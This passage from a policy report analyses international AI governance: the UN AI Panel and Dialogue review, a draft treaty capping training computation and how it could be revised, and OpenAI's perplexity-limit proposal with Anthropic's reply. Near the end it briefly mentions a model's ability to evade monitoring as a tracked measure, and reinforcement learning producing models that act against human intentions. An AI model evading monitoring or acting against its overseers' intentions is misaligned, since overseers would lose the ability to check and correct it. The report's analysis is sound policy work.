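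The speed of AI progress adds to these doubts. The Panel's first report, in July, gave a doubling time of roughly four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle. By November, METR's estimate was about 3.6 months, below that range. At METR's rate, task length would grow about fifteenfold between the Panel's report and the review in September 2027.

These doubts apply more to the Dialogue than to the Panel. The Panel's experts can correct an outdated figure in a thematic brief without consulting any government, and they have already begun publishing these briefs. The Dialogue meets once a year, and its common understandings will take months of consultation. The Assembly can decide on the two bodies without consensus, as the February vote showed, but it would find it harder to influence American developers over their government's objections.

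### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | Decision needed | What members would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | A resolution ending the bodies, or a failure to arrange meetings and appoint experts | What happens to unfinished reports |
| Renewal unchanged | Preferably a resolution confirming the present terms | Host events from 2028 and a new Panel from February 2029 |
| Longer or permanent mandate | A resolution with a new term, or with none | The next review date and steadier funding |
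| Added tasks | A resolution with new terms of reference | Who does the work, who pays and who controls the results |

A deliberate closure looks unlikely, because it would need a majority and only two states voted against the Panel's members. A gradual lapse is easier to imagine, since the Dialogue could miss its 2028 meeting if donors lost interest and governments postponed the decision.

Renewing the Panel and Dialogue on their present terms would be the easiest way to continue them. If the 117 states that supported the Panel in February did so again, they would have a majority even with all 193 members voting. Governments would not need to settle the dispute over the Panel's independence or decide what the Dialogue is for. The Assembly took this approach with the Internet Governance Forum, which it renewed several times before resolving complaints about how it worked.

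A longer or permanent mandate would help the Panel recruit experts and plan several reports ahead, though critics would lose some leverage. The Assembly could make the two bodies permanent and still set a date for examining their tasks, in line with the UN80 resolution. The shortest interval that resolution encourages is three years, which seems too long to wait to review the Panel's working methods, given the pace of AI. The Assembly could review those methods more often than it reviews whether the Panel should continue.

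The most ambitious result would be added tasks. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) propose a roadmap with six annexes. One would be a common framework for testing the most advanced models, with shared risk categories and basic disclosure requirements. Another would compare three ways to coordinate the existing AI bodies: a council, a mechanism linking UN agencies, and an observatory. Schoemaker would add peer review, in which countries examine one another's policies. After the Geneva meeting, five coalitions of campaign groups asked for a working group on false and manipulated content, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026).

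Most of these ideas go beyond the present design. Camelli and de Mooij themselves describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format" with no new money from the UN's regular budget. Governments could hardly agree on six detailed annexes in such a two-day meeting, so they would need separate negotiations. If the Panel wrote disclosure requirements, it would also come close to prescribing policy. The comparison of coordination models is the most feasible task, because experts could prepare it without committing any government.

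Funding could limit the choice more than voting does. Under the UN Charter, budget questions require a two-thirds majority, and members usually try to settle them by consensus. The United States would therefore have more influence over new funding than over the mandate. The Assembly could give the Panel a testing role by majority vote and then fail to provide the staff for it. Supporters could instead rely on donors, but contributions from AI companies would make the Panel's independence harder to defend.

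The Assembly could also treat the two bodies differently, although paragraph 12 mentions them together. It might renew the Dialogue for only two or three years and give the Panel a longer mandate, because the Panel's reports are useful whether or not governments agree. Developing countries would probably resist this, since the Dialogue, unlike the Panel, gives their governments a direct voice. The EU, which wants an independent Panel, could offer to support a longer Dialogue in return for their support for the Panel.

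## Draft AI agreements and their revision procedures

The UN Panel and the UN Dialogue can inform governments but cannot limit what AI developers do. Several proposed agreements would set such limits, and some specify who could change a limit once it was out of date. No governments have negotiated these agreements or used their revision rules, so analysts can check the arithmetic and the incentives but not the results.

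### A cap on the computation used in training

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. It contains a complete treaty of fifteen articles, each with explanatory notes. The treaty would delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers could build it safely. The drafters think this may take decades, and they accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

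The treaty would regulate training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The developer reports the run in advance, opens its code and data to inspection, uses only approved methods, and needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology |

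Further training of existing models has a lower cap of 10²³ operations. The main cap is about a third of the computation the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so developers had already passed it when the drafters wrote. The drafters chose a low number partly to allow for better training methods.

The draft limits the computation used to train a model, although its drafters would have preferred to limit what the model can do. They chose computation because a developer can count operations before training, while nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities that early. They describe the limits as best guesses, so the procedure for changing them is especially important.

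### Four ways to change the treaty

Two organs would run the treaty. The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China. It would appoint a Director-General for a four-year term to lead a technical body, which would monitor AI chips and training. The draft provides for four kinds of review or change:

| Procedure | Who decides | Role of the other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent change to a cap, to the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or to the limits on research | The Director-General alone, for 30 days; then the Council | None |
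| Ordinary change to numbers, definitions or inspection methods | The technical body, subject to a veto by any Council member | Each has a representative in the division that handles research limits |
| Amendment to the articles | The Council, by consensus | They may send recommendations, which the Council need not adopt |
| Review conference every three years | Nobody; the conference only assesses how the treaty is working | All may attend |

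The first two procedures are much faster than any treaty procedure described so far. An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol takes about a year, but the Director-General could lower the training cap in a day. Even an amendment needs no ratification and takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree.

The draft is less clear about ordinary changes. Article III has the technical body "propose" them, while Article XIV lets it make them, subject to a veto by Council members. If a Council member does not respond, the change would probably stand under Article XIV, but it would fail if a proposal needs approval. The drafters could remove the doubt by giving Council members a deadline for using their veto.

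Article XIII provides the evidence for these changes. The technical body may test any model whose training it approved and use the results to judge whether the thresholds need revision. It is also meant to watch for new ways of using existing models, since better prompting could make a model much more capable without further training. The Director-General may publish detailed findings if this seems necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. The article links evidence to revision more closely than most treaties do, but it sets no schedule for the tests, and no result obliges the technical body to propose a change.

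A government would probably have to rewrite the draft before adopting it today. The draft mainly controls training because, in August 2025, running existing models did not seem to speed up AI research much. The drafters warned that once models could automate a large part of that research, a treaty would also have to control how people ran them. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was that progress had doubled from its earlier rate. If that estimate is right, one of the draft's main assumptions held for little more than a year.

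### How an unrevised cap goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The drafters use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a cap that nobody revised would become looser every year:

| Years after the start | What the cap of 10²⁴ is worth in first-year methods | Cap needed to keep ability at its original level |
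|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |

After one year, developers could legally train a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3. After three years, when the first review conference met, they could train models under the cap that would initially have required 27 times the permitted computation.

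After about four years and two months, a run at the lower threshold of 10²² operations would produce what had once taken 10²⁴. Developers could then train the most capable models the treaty originally allowed without approval or a large data center. The draft does not require clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, to be in monitored facilities. A 16-chip cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and takes roughly a week to perform 10²² operations.

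The threefold rate is an average from before AI systems contributed much to AI research, and it may now be too low. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. If research on training algorithms went twice as fast, methods would improve ninefold a year, and after three years the cap would allow 729 times the original computation instead of 27 times.

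Article VIII of the draft agreement restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training methods that avoid monitored facilities, and on faster AI chips. It leaves research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, unrestricted. If the restrictions held the yearly improvement in training efficiency to 20%, an unrevised cap would, after three years, allow training equivalent to only about 1.7 times the original computation. How long the cap remains effective therefore depends heavily on whether governments can enforce the research restrictions.

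Enforcement would be difficult but perhaps possible. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to their most advanced work. Inspectors could interview many of them, and the treaty would protect whistleblowers. But a handful of researchers with ordinary computers would be much harder to find, and a single discovery can matter a great deal. According to an estimate the drafters cite, the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7, which is equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

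### Could two vetoes freeze the limit?

Suppose the technical body learns on 1 March that a new method has cut the computation needed sevenfold. That same day, the Director-General lowers the cap to a seventh of its value. China supports the change, but the United States thinks the evidence is weak. After 30 days the lower cap lapses, and developers may again use 10²⁴ operations with a method seven times as efficient.

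Scher and colleagues defend the vetoes as protection against short-term pressure to relax the treaty. The vetoes do stop either government from unilaterally raising the number in the text. But as training methods improve, keeping the same number gradually relaxes the limit. A government whose companies had the best training methods would gain most from keeping the number unchanged, and could do so with a single veto.

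Their second answer, which has some merit, is that a small council can act quickly. If each member has an 80% chance of supporting a necessary change and the members decide independently, the chance that all of them support it is 64% with two members, 33% with five, and 11% with ten. The drafters leave room for the Council to grow and mention the permanent members of the UN Security Council as states that may want special treatment. Each addition would make the treaty more widely acceptable but harder to revise.

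The draft also contains a partial remedy that its notes do not emphasize. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval from both the American and the Chinese inspector, so if one government blocked a lower cap, the other could still refuse individual runs that used the new method. This would work only above 10²² operations, and each side could retaliate by refusing the other's projects.

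A simpler solution would be to make the cap fall automatically. The treaty could divide it by three each year unless the whole Council agreed to keep it. A single veto would then prevent the limit from loosening rather than from tightening. If the research restrictions worked well, the cap would soon be stricter than necessary, but both governments would have a reason to correct that.

For other countries, the problem is that they have no vote, so the Council can amend any article without their consent, including the one that allows military strikes on data centers as a last resort. A state that objects can leave with twelve months' notice, but it must remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. The other parties could still take action against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. The drafters expect states to join anyway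 for access to chips, for security and, if necessary, to avoid sanctions. Those incentives may be enough for small states, but joining without a vote would be a lot to ask of India or France.

### Could the Director-General abuse the emergency power?

An official who can change a worldwide limit overnight could make expensive mistakes or favor one country's companies. The 30-day limit reduces the damage for training, because most developers could postpone a run for a month. Emergency changes to the research limits would be more serious, because the treaty requires governments to punish prohibited research and a scientist's project could become illegal overnight.

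Scher and colleagues acknowledge that overzealous officials might impose misguided restrictions with little benefit, and rely on the Council to stop them. The Council can recall the Director-General, but its decisions require consensus, so one member could probably protect an official the other wanted to remove. The draft also has no rule against imposing the same emergency measure again on the thirty-first day. A Director-General could do this to keep a necessary limit in place, or to avoid the Council altogether.

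The 30-day period may guard against bad uses of the power, but it may also be too short for good ones, because two rival governments would have to examine new technical evidence and agree on it in that time. The drafters could allow a single Council member to extend an emergency limit once, perhaps for six months. Neither government could then end the limit immediately or make it permanent on its own.

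### A UN-centered framework

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) would put the United Nations at the center instead of two governments. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. Contributors include many Chinese universities and companies, such as Alibaba and Tencent, and researchers from Europe, Brazil and Sri Lanka. They argue that fragmented governance and rival national priorities make cooperation harder while AI incidents are becoming more common. They count about 400 incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, although better reporting may explain part of the increase.

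The two proposals differ most over countries outside the leading group. The superintelligence draft depends on denying AI chips to states that do not join. The UN-centered proposal criticizes export controls as zero-sum and says they reduce cooperation. It also emphasizes equal access to AI and fair representation for all countries. Developing countries would probably find this more attractive, but a body that included every state could hardly change a technical limit within a day.

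The contributors look to other fields for models of governance. In trade and human rights, governments already review one another at set intervals. The WTO examines the trade policies of the four largest traders every three years, of the next sixteen every five years, and of most others every seven. An AI body could review the countries with the most computing power more often than the rest. The UN's human-rights review, by contrast, covers every member on the same cycle of about five years. Both review governments' conduct, so an AI body would need a separate procedure for revising its rules.

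### A general treaty first, with protocols later

Governments could also begin with a framework treaty with general duties and regular meetings of the parties, and add precise limits later in separate protocols. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer worked this way. Governments adopted it in 1985 without binding limits on particular chemicals, then added those limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. *International AI Institutions*, the review of proposed AI bodies, names treaty-based regulatory frameworks as a subject for further research.

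Separate protocols are useful when states agree about a danger but not yet about numerical limits. A state could accept the reporting rules without accepting limits on research. Each protocol can also have its own revision procedure. For AI, the parties could let a technical committee adjust a protocol on reporting but require ratification for any change to a protocol on inspections.

Scher and colleagues think that, in practice, separate agreements would probably cover different parts of their draft, as happened with nuclear weapons. Governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the arms-reduction treaties at different times. They also describe a staged version of their plan that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures and reaches the full restrictions later.

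The main weakness of a framework treaty is that it does not force anyone to negotiate the protocols. WHO's tobacco convention dates from 2003, but governments adopted its first protocol, on illicit trade, only in 2012, and it took effect in 2018. Such a long wait would make little sense for a limit that loosens threefold each year. Negotiators could reduce this problem by adopting the framework together with an initial protocol, even one with modest limits. Protocols also bind only the states that ratify them.

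### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

In late 2026, the leading AI companies began to discuss limits of their own. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported that Pachocki had called for industry-wide limits in November. A week after his call, on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

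*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two proposed principles. First, developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Second, a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

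The proposal leaves out most of what a revision procedure needs. As Constantin notes, it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little harsh, because a limit that applies until a company demonstrates adequate monitoring could last a long time. But if each company judged its own safeguards, competition would give it a reason to judge them generously. A shared limit would also need a rule for tightening it if the safeguards turned out weaker than they had seemed.

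### What perplexity measures

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure and calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from large amounts of writing. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called pretraining loss.

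A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a cap on computation, which is that it applies to the result of pretraining. If a new method trains the same model with a third of the operations, the computation cap becomes looser but the perplexity limit does not. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently, according to a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Pretraining loss has also remained informative while many tests of AI ability have become too easy.

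*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki named with his own proposal. Perplexity scores from different companies are hard to compare and do not correspond directly to practical tests of what a model can do. They also miss progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

### Anthropic's reply

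Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The most important drawback of a perplexity limit is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

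Kaplan also thinks that companies could evade the limit with almost no downside, by changing training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Third, he worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to recent incidents.

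In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, capabilities improved 52% as fast at equal perplexity as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If a limit had the same effect everywhere, three years under an unchanged limit would still bring about 19 months of normal progress (range: about 13 to 27 months).

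Ivanov tested the measure used to set a limit, not a procedure for revising it, and he is unsure whether his result applies to the most advanced models. The true slowdown could well be smaller, since companies under such a limit would put more money and staff into reinforcement learning. His result still suggests that both kinds of limit need regular revision, because a computation cap doesn't account for better methods, nor a perplexity limit for better training after the first stage.

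### Can any measure resist gaming?

Larsen and colleagues point out that a developer could game perplexity by building a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Suppose a model has a perplexity of 8, and its developer then trains it to give any word containing a "Z" a probability of one in a million. If one word in a hundred contains a "Z", the model's perplexity rises to about 9. It now looks weaker, although it can do nearly everything it could before. Inspectors could catch this trick by leaving such words out of the test, but a company could invent less obvious ones.

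They conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development. They think it would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because it at least involves a definite number.

Developers could also manipulate a count of operations by splitting one large run into several small ones, using less precise arithmetic, or moving most of the work into later training. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by including reinforcement learning and other later training in their definition of a training run, and by adjusting the count for arithmetic precision. Inspectors would also check the code and allow only approved techniques. These measures make cheating harder, but they do not cover the computation a finished model uses to work through a problem. Scher and colleagues note that improving results this way could weaken their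 treaty.

Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company would find it harder to manipulate all three measures than to manipulate loss alone. But the measures will sometimes disagree, so a treaty would have to specify what happens when they do. If crossing any one threshold stopped development, a single faulty test could halt a harmless project. If development stopped only when all the thresholds were crossed, a company could continue by manipulating just one measure.

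As with triggers for a review, an agreement could avoid this choice if crossing a threshold led only to an examination, here by outside experts. The experts would also need the power to replace a measure once companies had learned to game it, without waiting for the governments or companies bound by the limit to agree.
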